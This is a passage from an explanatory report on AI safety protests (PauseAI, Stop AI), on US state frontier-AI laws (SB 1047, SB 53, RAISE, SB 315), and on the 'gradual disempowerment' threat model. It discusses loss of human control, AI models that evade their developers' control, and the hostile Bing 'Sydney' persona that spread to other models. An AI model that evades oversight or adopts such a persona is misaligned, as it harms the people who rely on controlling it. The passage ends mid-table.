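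PauseAI expected more than 100 people outside DeepMind's London office on 30 June, but later estimates of the turnout are about 60 and about 75. The group asked only that Google keep its existing promises, including timely and transparent reports on its testing. Volunteers then emailed their members of Parliament, and on 29 August PauseAI published an open letter signed by 60 British lawmakers from several parties, including former defence secretary Des Browne. Fortune reported the lawmakers' accusation in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

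This was the clearest response that PauseAI got from people with power before 2026. Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests the letter may have helped, but Google may have had other reasons. PauseAI UK also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which took place in December 2025, and it believes that three MPs used its notes in their speeches. Such debates do not bind the government. There was also little interest in Parliament. When the group screened a documentary there in October, two MPs and one peer came.

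The complaint probably got as far as it did because it was narrow. It named a company and a written promise, and an MP could endorse it without holding any view about extinction. PauseAI (2025) conceded that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that a company which ignored its commitments while the risks were low would be harder to hold to them later. Some protesters were less restrained. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, told the Islington Tribune (*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*) that AI would "kill you and your kids" unless governments regulated it soon.

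### Stop AI's blockades and the hunger strikes

PauseAI does not allow its members to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through the group but thought civil disobedience would work faster, and in 2024 they helped found Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. Morgan (2026), who interviewed Reichstadter and other members for the magazine UnHerd, writes that Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) and on anything more capable. In July 2025 the group also called on the US government to shut down OpenAI.

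Members blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut, and the police arrested several of them at OpenAI. They welcomed a trial because a jury would have to hear about the risk of extinction. In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco public defender's office walked on stage at a public event and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to testify. The incident made national news. Reichstadter and another member were still awaiting trial in February 2026 over protests at OpenAI a year earlier.

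By then Reichstadter had left Stop AI, after internal disputes in August 2025. On 1 September he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build general intelligence. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, fasted outside DeepMind in London for about a week, and a few others fasted elsewhere, including in India. Trazzi told Transformer that he had found a short PauseAI protest frustrating and wanted to do something a company could not easily ignore.

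Morgan reports that several technology publications covered the strikes, but neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded. Few protesters could make a greater sacrifice, and Bawn gives sacrifice as one reason to believe an interested source. A strike is good evidence that the striker is sincere, but a company or a legislator learns nothing new from it about whether he is right. A company that expects its rivals to carry on also has little reason to stop for him.

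### The break with Sam Kirchner

In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. The group had marched under a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall thought that people shut down when they become too frightened, and he began to move the group away from talking only about extinction.

Kirchner apparently disliked the change. According to Hall, he walked out of a planning meeting in November, returned to ask for access to the group's funds, and struck Hall several times when the group refused. Hall also says that Kirchner said he had given up on non-violence, and that he later apologised. The reporting does not include Kirchner's account of the meeting. Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared within days.

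Stop AI then warned OpenAI and the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people working at AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI members called the warning a precaution and said they knew of no specific threat. No attack took place. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, and nobody has established what he intended or what happened to him.

Both groups condemned violence, and PauseAI stressed that it had no connection with Kirchner or Stop AI. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, urged other campaigners to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Stop AI held its last public event of the year at San Francisco City Hall, where members with lanterns prayed for the safety of everyone, including the employees of AI companies.

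### A small movement with two causes

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, found in 2025 that the AI safety movement was small and mostly in the richer countries of the Global North (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*). It put the share of the world's AI funding that goes to civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1%. Nearly all AI funding is commercial investment, however, so PauseAI's own accounts give a better sense of scale. PauseAI spent under $600,000 in its first three years, across more than 15 countries, according to da Rui and Fournes. In 2026 its British branch had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month to work behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up to events. By contrast, a network of super PACs with backers from the AI industry started in August 2025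 with more than $100 million.

Rogers and colleagues also describe a split between people who campaign against present harms, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, and those who campaign against extinction. Largely the same two camps argued over the letters of 2023. Cathy Rogers suggested to Transformer that they might find a common goal if they met regularly, just as climate groups with very different tactics agree on limiting warming. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expected such an alliance to attract many passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and gave arguments over data centres' water use as an example. The two camps marched together in London in February 2026.

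Gradual disempowerment ought to interest both camps, but it is hard to be angry about. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a writer from Social Change Lab says a movement needs grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political opportunities. Grievances come first, but people mostly enjoy their new AI tools, and factories automate little by little. The Hollywood writers and actors who struck in 2023 are an exception. They had unions and could see which work the studios wanted to hand to machines.

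### Whether disruption helps moderate groups

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's militants on its moderates a radical flank effect, which can help or hurt the moderates. Herbert Haines found in the 1980s that moderate American civil rights organisations had received more money from outside donors as militant groups became prominent in the 1960s. In experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, participants read about a movement with a moderate faction and a second faction that used either mild or radical tactics. When the second faction used radical tactics, support for the moderates increased because they looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

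Some evidence comes from real protests too. Markus Ostarek, Rogers and others surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is a correlation, and people who follow the news closely may differ in other ways. Rogers also points to Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads and was unpopular. The group announced that it had failed, but she credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, on which moderate groups then won policy changes.

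Omar Wasow's research on the 1960s found that violent protests pushed white American voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. Rogers also warns that violence can tarnish a whole movement.

Much of this may not apply to AI. Most people in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades. Stop AI blocked the doors of one company, and few people could have named either Stop AI or a moderate group to compare it with. When the public barely knows a movement, its most alarming member may become the only one people know. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht opposes any attempt to build popular pressure for safety policy. He expects a popular movement to adopt crude or unworkable proposals, and serious organisations to suffer by association with protesters who look like cranks. Insulate Britain also drew attention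 to home insulation, which a government could simply pay for. The AI groups could offer moderates no comparable measure against a slow loss of human influence.

### Slow loss of control in the groups' own materials

These groups mention slow loss of control, though rarely by name and usually as a step toward something worse. PauseAI's index of its web pages in March 2026 includes pages on extinction, AI takeover and cyberattacks, but none with gradual disempowerment in the title. Some pages may still discuss it. An undated PauseAI flyer bases its case on experts' warnings about extinction. Da Rui and Fournes name gradual disempowerment in a list of dangers that AI companies worry about too little.

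PauseAI comes closest to the idea in a 2026 campaign page, *AI is not just coming for your job*. There it describes AI systems deciding who gets a job, a loan or bail, with nobody to call when they are wrong, and asks what society would be like once the workers AI had replaced lost their say in it. This is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe than the pause letter's question about jobs was. However, the page soon turns to superintelligence and extinction, and the proposed remedy is still a pause on the most dangerous systems. PauseAI UK likewise treats job losses both as important in themselves and as a way to lead people to concern about extinction.

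Stop AI has moved further from a focus on extinction. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, told Morgan that the group now also talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and she blames corporations that "don't care what happens to people." Her complaint is about who holds power, so it is close to gradual disempowerment, but it depends on someone being at fault. The benefits agency that hands its decisions to software is trying to serve claimants well, and blockading its offices would mostly inconvenience those claimants.

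PauseAI's proposal has a similar gap. It would allow even safe, controllable AI only under "strong democratic control", but its stated reason is that a superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country. The agency it proposes would test models for dangerous capabilities, but software that decides benefit claims accurately might have none. Da Rui and Fournes do recognise that AI companies become harder to restrain as public infrastructure comes to depend on their systems. This is a reason to watch how institutions use AI as well as how companies train it.

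The 2026 campaign also collects stories from workers, patients, students and parents about how AI is changing their lives, which could bring legislators some complaints they would not otherwise hear. Most of the stories will probably come from people who have lost work or had a bad experience with an AI system, so they are likely to show errors and job losses well before they show that an agency can no longer manage without its software.

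## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed it

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 to put binding duties on companies like OpenAI. He wrote it with three sponsors, which in California means outside organisations that propose a bill and lobby for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee names them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now called Encode. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had left every request out of its 2023 statement on extinction, whereas SB 1047 contained about twenty pages of requirements.

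### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both houses passed, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered any model made by further training a covered model, if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but could have adjusted the dollar thresholds only for inflation.

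The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
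- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to promptly shut down every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy.

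Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to run those tests and record them in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

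The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent risk to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For the cheapest covered model, 10% would have been about $10 million. Employees could report a model that they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law.

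### The lobbying for and against the bill

The Senate passed an early version in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, with seven abstentions, according to The American Prospect. The sponsors had put together an unusual group of supporters that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union, which represents many public-sector workers.

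Trade associations led the opposition. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the California Chamber of Commerce, the Association of National Advertisers and the AI Alliance among the critics. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed the bill. So did OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. The company argued that the federal government should be the one to regulate frontier models.

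Some opponents objected to the bill's design. The computer scientist Andrew Ng told KQED that it was a mistake to regulate AI technology instead of harmful applications, and that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly for researchers to study. Other objections were to provisions the bill did not contain. Brookings (2024) found that possible misrepresentations of the text had influenced the final amendments, so the sponsors may have made some concessions to correct a false impression.

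Wiener made the main concessions in August. He dropped the proposed state regulator for frontier models but kept a nine-member board with a smaller role. He also removed the perjury charge for false statements to the state and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, as earlier drafts had required. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund presented the changes as a response to industry, academics and open-source developers.

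The concessions nearly won over Anthropic. In a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee (2024), the company had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its harms, according to Fortune (2024), but he still worried about overly broad enforcement. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), counted Anthropic as a supporter, which slightly overstates what Amodei wrote. It gives the Assembly's vote on 28 August as 41 to 9, a first count to which other members could still add their votes that evening. The Senate accepted the amended bill the next day.

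### Four polls with four different questions

Polls put support for SB 1047 anywhere from 28% to 78%. The lowest figure comes from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo by a partner in the polling firm Bold Decision. Respondents first read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and then that the bill would make small startups "potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The question did not mention safety. It was also misleading about startups, since few small companies can spend $100 million on training one model. The American Prospect reports that, just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll showing a plurality against the bill, which was apparently this one.

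The supporters' question was nearly as one-sided. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a requirement to test the most powerful systems for catastrophic harm, "such as disrupting the financial system", and to add reasonable safeguards. It mentioned no costs or objections, and 77% of respondents were in favour. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used almost the same wording with voters across the country. It then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, without offering "unsure" as an answer, and 80% said yes.

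For the most informative poll, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, agreed the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill. In the poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, respondents read that opponents feared harm to open-source AI and competition, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons.

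| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not published |
| Rosenblatt | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

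Support was weaker on other questions in the AIPI poll. After reading more arguments from both sides, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When respondents learned who was on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. More Californians probably favoured the bill than opposed it, but the margin depended on what respondents had just read. None of the published questions covered whether a veto would change anybody's vote. AIPI says that AI was less salient than other political issues because its effects had so far been moderate.

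### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected above all to defining dangerous models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that did not cover them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems.

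Senator Scott Wiener replied that the message faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much. His office quoted him as saying that nobody can enforce the companies' voluntary promises, which "rarely work out well for the public".

Newsom's complaint about critical decisions comes closer to gradual disempowerment than anything in the bill, but it was probably not the deciding reason for his veto. A year later he signed a law that also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, puts its heaviest duties on even larger companies, and takes no more account of critical decisions than SB 1047 did. The new law lacks SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement, its audits and its larger fines. This suggests that Newsom objected mainly to duties that could stop a company or cost it a lot of money, although he may also have changed his mind about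 thresholds.

The sponsors had done well on the five requirements of an alarm. Newsom accepted that there was a danger and agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he vetoed the bill. The sponsors had persuaded both chambers of the legislature, and the industry then had to persuade only the governor. His veto message begins by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. Those companies would remember if he signed the bill, while the voters who told pollsters they wanted him to sign it were unlikely to remember a veto, which is roughly what Olson's theory of large groups predicts. The legislature has also not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years.

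The concessions therefore secured the bill's passage and Anthropic's qualified approval, but Governor Newsom still vetoed it. A stricter bill would have given him more reasons for a veto, so the outcome does not show that the sponsors should have refused to compromise. They might have done better to find out earlier which duties he would accept, which is roughly what happened next.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

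Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. In between, an expert working group that Newsom had convened published recommendations on frontier AI. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that the bill would put those recommendations into law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) replaces most of SB 1047's prohibitions with disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection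 Committee points out that the bill sets no particular standard for any of this. A company with a weak framework complies with the law as long as it publishes and follows that framework.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025), which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the full duties.

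New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or to replace its entire text with that of California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she then reached a compromise with its author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who ran for Congress the following year. The compromise took a good deal from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million and that the law's start date moved to January 2027. Bores kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a dedicated state office will run the law.

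Illinois's SB 315 requires the audits that the sponsors of SB 1047 had wanted and lost. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and from January 2028 large developers must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Advocates had also sought audits in California and New York without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. By then part of the industry wanted more state laws, provided they matched. CNHI reports that Illinois legislators were working towards a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, and the state Senate voted for the bill by 52 to 5.

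| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
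| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

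### What the failed bill contributed

SB 1047 influenced some of the wording in the later bills. New York's first version defined a safety incident by four events, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The list, which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets out, follows SB 1047 almost word for word. Hochul's compromise replaced it with California's newer and narrower definition. SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Other shared features came from elsewhere, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations, which had already appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

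SB 1047 also gave later efforts an experienced author, a coalition and a governor who had promised to work on the subject. Without SB 1047, California would probably have acted later, and New York and Illinois would have had less to copy. But a similar law might have passed anyway. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so that law mainly made the practice compulsory and stopped companies from quietly abandoning it.

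The veto influenced these laws at least as much as the bill did. Other legislators learned from it which duties the governor of a state with a large AI industry would reject, and none of the three later laws bans a dangerous release or requires a shutdown. The sponsors can fairly claim to have started the process that led to all three, but they had wanted to require adequate safety measures, and the laws instead require companies to describe the measures they have.

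### The benefits agency under each law

Suppose the benefits agency that hands 40% of its remaining cases to AI each year is a California state agency, and its software runs on a model large enough to be covered by all these laws. The laws would place duties on the company that trained the model but none on the agency, which is only a customer.

After six years, the system meets part of SB 1047's definition of critical harm. It "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which is half of the clause on unsupervised crime. The other half requires death, injury or loss of property, and conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, and deciding claims accurately is not a crime. A lawyer might try the catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security", arguing that the state can no longer run one of its own programmes. But the harm would have to be as severe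 as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and in the sixth year nobody has suffered any harm.

The incident reports would not help either. The developer would have had to report a model that acted "other than at the request of a user", but this one does what the agency requests.

Only the shutdown rules touched on dependence. A developer ordering a full shutdown would have had to consider whether it "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure", a term the bill defined broadly enough to include systems vital to economic security. A company that took this seriously might have asked its public-sector customers how they would manage without the model, but the bill did not require it to ask in advance or to tell the state the answer. The later laws omitted both the shutdown requirement and this provision about disruptions.

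Laws in California, New York and Illinois now all define catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The agency's handover would not meet this definition, because it consists of six lawful annual decisions by managers and the model stays under control throughout.

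Even a large failure might not count. If a faulty update wrongly stopped payments to 100,000 claimants who were each owed $12,000, they would lose $1.2 billion. The state might call that one incident, but the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. If the agency were federal, its lawful activity would be exempt anyway.

All three states must set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, an arrangement that resembles fire-alarm oversight. A worried caseworker could fill in the form, but she could not give the date of the incident or explain why it qualified, both of which are required. The authorities must review reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover the developer's employees, so they would not cover her.

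The other duties don't cover the agency's situation for similar reasons. A transparency report lists a model's intended uses, but not how far any customer has come to depend on it. The regular summaries of internal use cover use within the developer's own offices. In Illinois, the auditor will check whether the developer complied with the law and followed its own framework, which covers catastrophic risk.

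An older California law would do more. According to the legislature's digest of SB 53, it requires the state's Department of Technology to keep an inventory of every high-risk automated decision system that a state agency uses or plans to use. This is a small form of police-patrol oversight, and the inventory should include the benefits software from the first year. But if it records only which systems exist, it would not show that the share of cases people decide had fallen from 60% in the first year to 5% in the sixth.

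### Whether the laws could be widened

The sponsors are only partly to blame for this. A law with penalties has to specify in advance what a company must avoid, clearly enough for a court to decide whether it complied. A loss of human influence cannot be counted the way fifty casualties can. Critics already called SB 1047 vague, and the later laws omitted its catch-all for other grave harms, the only part that might have covered a slower danger. A bill against gradual disempowerment would have been even vaguer and would probably have failed in committee.

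This argument is strong when applied to penalties but much weaker when applied to reports, because a legislature can ask for a number without defining a harm. Counting the share of benefit claims that people decide is easier than estimating the probability that a model will help somebody make a weapon, which developers already have to assess. The reporting duty would have to fall on the agency, as the inventory duty does. Ng and Newsom both wanted the law to focus more on how people use AI. Such a duty would be consistent with that, although neither proposed it and the agency's use of AI is not obviously harmful.

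Supporters of the disclosure laws can also reply that legislators often begin with a narrow law and add to it. Audit requirements failed in two states before passing in a third. One early reader in the AI safety community called the act a great step in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* and hoped that later legislation would build on it. But so far legislators have added duties without widening the range of harms the laws cover. The successors to SB 1047 defined harm more narrowly than it did. They doubled the damage threshold, dropped the catch-all, and required that the harm come from a single incident.

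The laws provide for their own revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update three definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This requirement does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows more, since the new office may consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could perhaps ask developers which public services depend on their models, though a company could object that the act's purpose is to prevent catastrophes. The office must also report every year from January 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*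 provides for a similar report from January 2029. If the benefits agency began its handover in January 2027, people would by then be deciding 36% of its cases.

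## The 2025 argument that control could be lost slowly, and the signs that would show it

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that gradual disempowerment could become a catastrophe without any single incident, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Eight months later, Newsom signed the first of the state laws on frontier AI, all of which define a catastrophe as a single incident.

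### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, despite wars, human trafficking and other terrible exceptions. People keep it that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to function. A company has to pay workers if it cannot run without them, and a government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need protects people more than their deliberate choices do, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

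In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. If AI can also do the rest, workers will have no harder tasks to move to, and most of the money will stop going to them unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale.

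Economists object that people can always find work at some wage, because even a superior competitor gains by leaving some tasks to others. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that he accepted this in principle, but that hiring people has costs besides their wages. Employers would not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, he said, and an AI-run company might likewise turn down adults.

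This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that does not. Governments tax and regulate employment more heavily than software. Students and employers may stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, which would make people less competitive even before AI had those skills. Duvenaud expects that, even in a society where everyone would rather keep people in charge, letting a human surgeon operate will one day look as reckless as "Take Your Kid to Work Day" in an operating theatre.

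The argument about culture is harder to test. Ideas used to need human followers, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected sex and violence, although a crusade also contributed to their disappearance. AI systems that write, recommend and read one another's work could keep a harmful idea in circulation without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues point to Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

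### States that stop needing taxpayers

States rely on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance helped make states more responsive. A government that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

"Gradual Disempowerment" draws its main comparison with rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. A government that does not need to tax its citizens has less reason to bargain with them, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. The government can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI profits replaced wages as the main source of tax revenue, a country without oil could end up in the same position.

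The comparison is suggestive, but it does not settle what would happen to an established democracy. Norway was democratic before it found oil and has remained so. However, it still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run its hospitals and army, so its example does not show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state could make one another worse instead of correcting one another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they depend on the government for money, while the government depends less on them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to win rules and attitudes that favour further automation.

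### Losing a share of influence and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. In this outcome, labour's share of GDP falls toward zero and people live on investments or state payments, perhaps very comfortably, while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. The researchers compare human culture in this future with Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce and share more art than before with the help of modern tools, even though Indigenous people have little influence over the countries around them.

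In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Companies run by AI could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment cost almost nothing. Laws could become too complicated for anyone to follow without a machine's help. The milder outcome could lead to this one, since people who had lost their influence would have trouble preventing further losses.

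Dependence on AI does not always have such results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that test, the benefits agency's handover would not be permanent even in the seventh year, though reversing it would be far harder than in the first.

People can also lose influence without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at the same time. Claimants, caseworkers and ministers might all lose influence over benefits, which makes it hard for a campaigner to identify who is to blame.

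### Slow damage that ends in a collapse

A year earlier, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) had distinguished decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or leaves humanity unable to recover. An accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions that weaken society until it can no longer survive a shock it once could have.

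In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged videos have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who already distrust their governments and the news cannot organise a response. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, cited in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), is a small precedent for slow adoption followed by sudden failure. Traders had taken years to hand their work to fast algorithms, and American share prices then plunged and rebounded in under half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value.

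Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a disaster that everyone would notice, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that might have no such ending. Her scenario would give campaigners a focusing event, but too late to be of much use. The public would probably blame the hackers and demand safer power grids instead of asking what had made society so fragile.

Her distinction also bears on the quarrel over the 2023 letters. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that year that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms Gebru studies could be early stages of the kind of catastrophe Hinton fears, and a regulator who treats the two separately could overlook how one leads to the other.

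### Why a late protest might fail

A government listens to protesters partly because they could also stop working, withhold taxes or refuse to serve in the army, and because its own soldiers might refuse to fire on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken each of these constraints. A state that had automated its police and army would need fewer people to obey its orders, and better surveillance could let it break up unrest before a crowd formed. Even a government that did not want to repress anyone could more safely ignore a march by people whose work it did not need.

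Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that citizens who lived on state payments might become full-time activists, because campaigning for larger payments would be their only way to get richer. Governments would then have a reason to limit the public's influence, and might ban companies from selling AI that helped people organise protests. He thinks the most likely course is a slow weakening of people's connection to the state, followed by something much faster, such as a coup.

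All this is speculative, and votes could keep their value longer than strikes, because a government that no longer needs workers may still need to win an election. But if people bring in little revenue and cannot effectively resist, a government will lose less by taking away their rights. Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators wait for complaints, works only while ignoring the people complaining would hurt the legislators. A campaign against gradual disempowerment would therefore have to succeed early, when people still have plenty of influence and there is little harm to point to.

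### What could be measured

An early alarm would need evidence of a trend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for the economy, culture and politics, but don't say what level of any of them should cause concern. Kasirzadeh also leaves thresholds to later work, so the warning signs in the table are only suggestions. The middle column lists some data that exist or that somebody could compile, and private researchers may have estimates of the rest.

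| Proposed measure | Relevant data | Possible warning sign |
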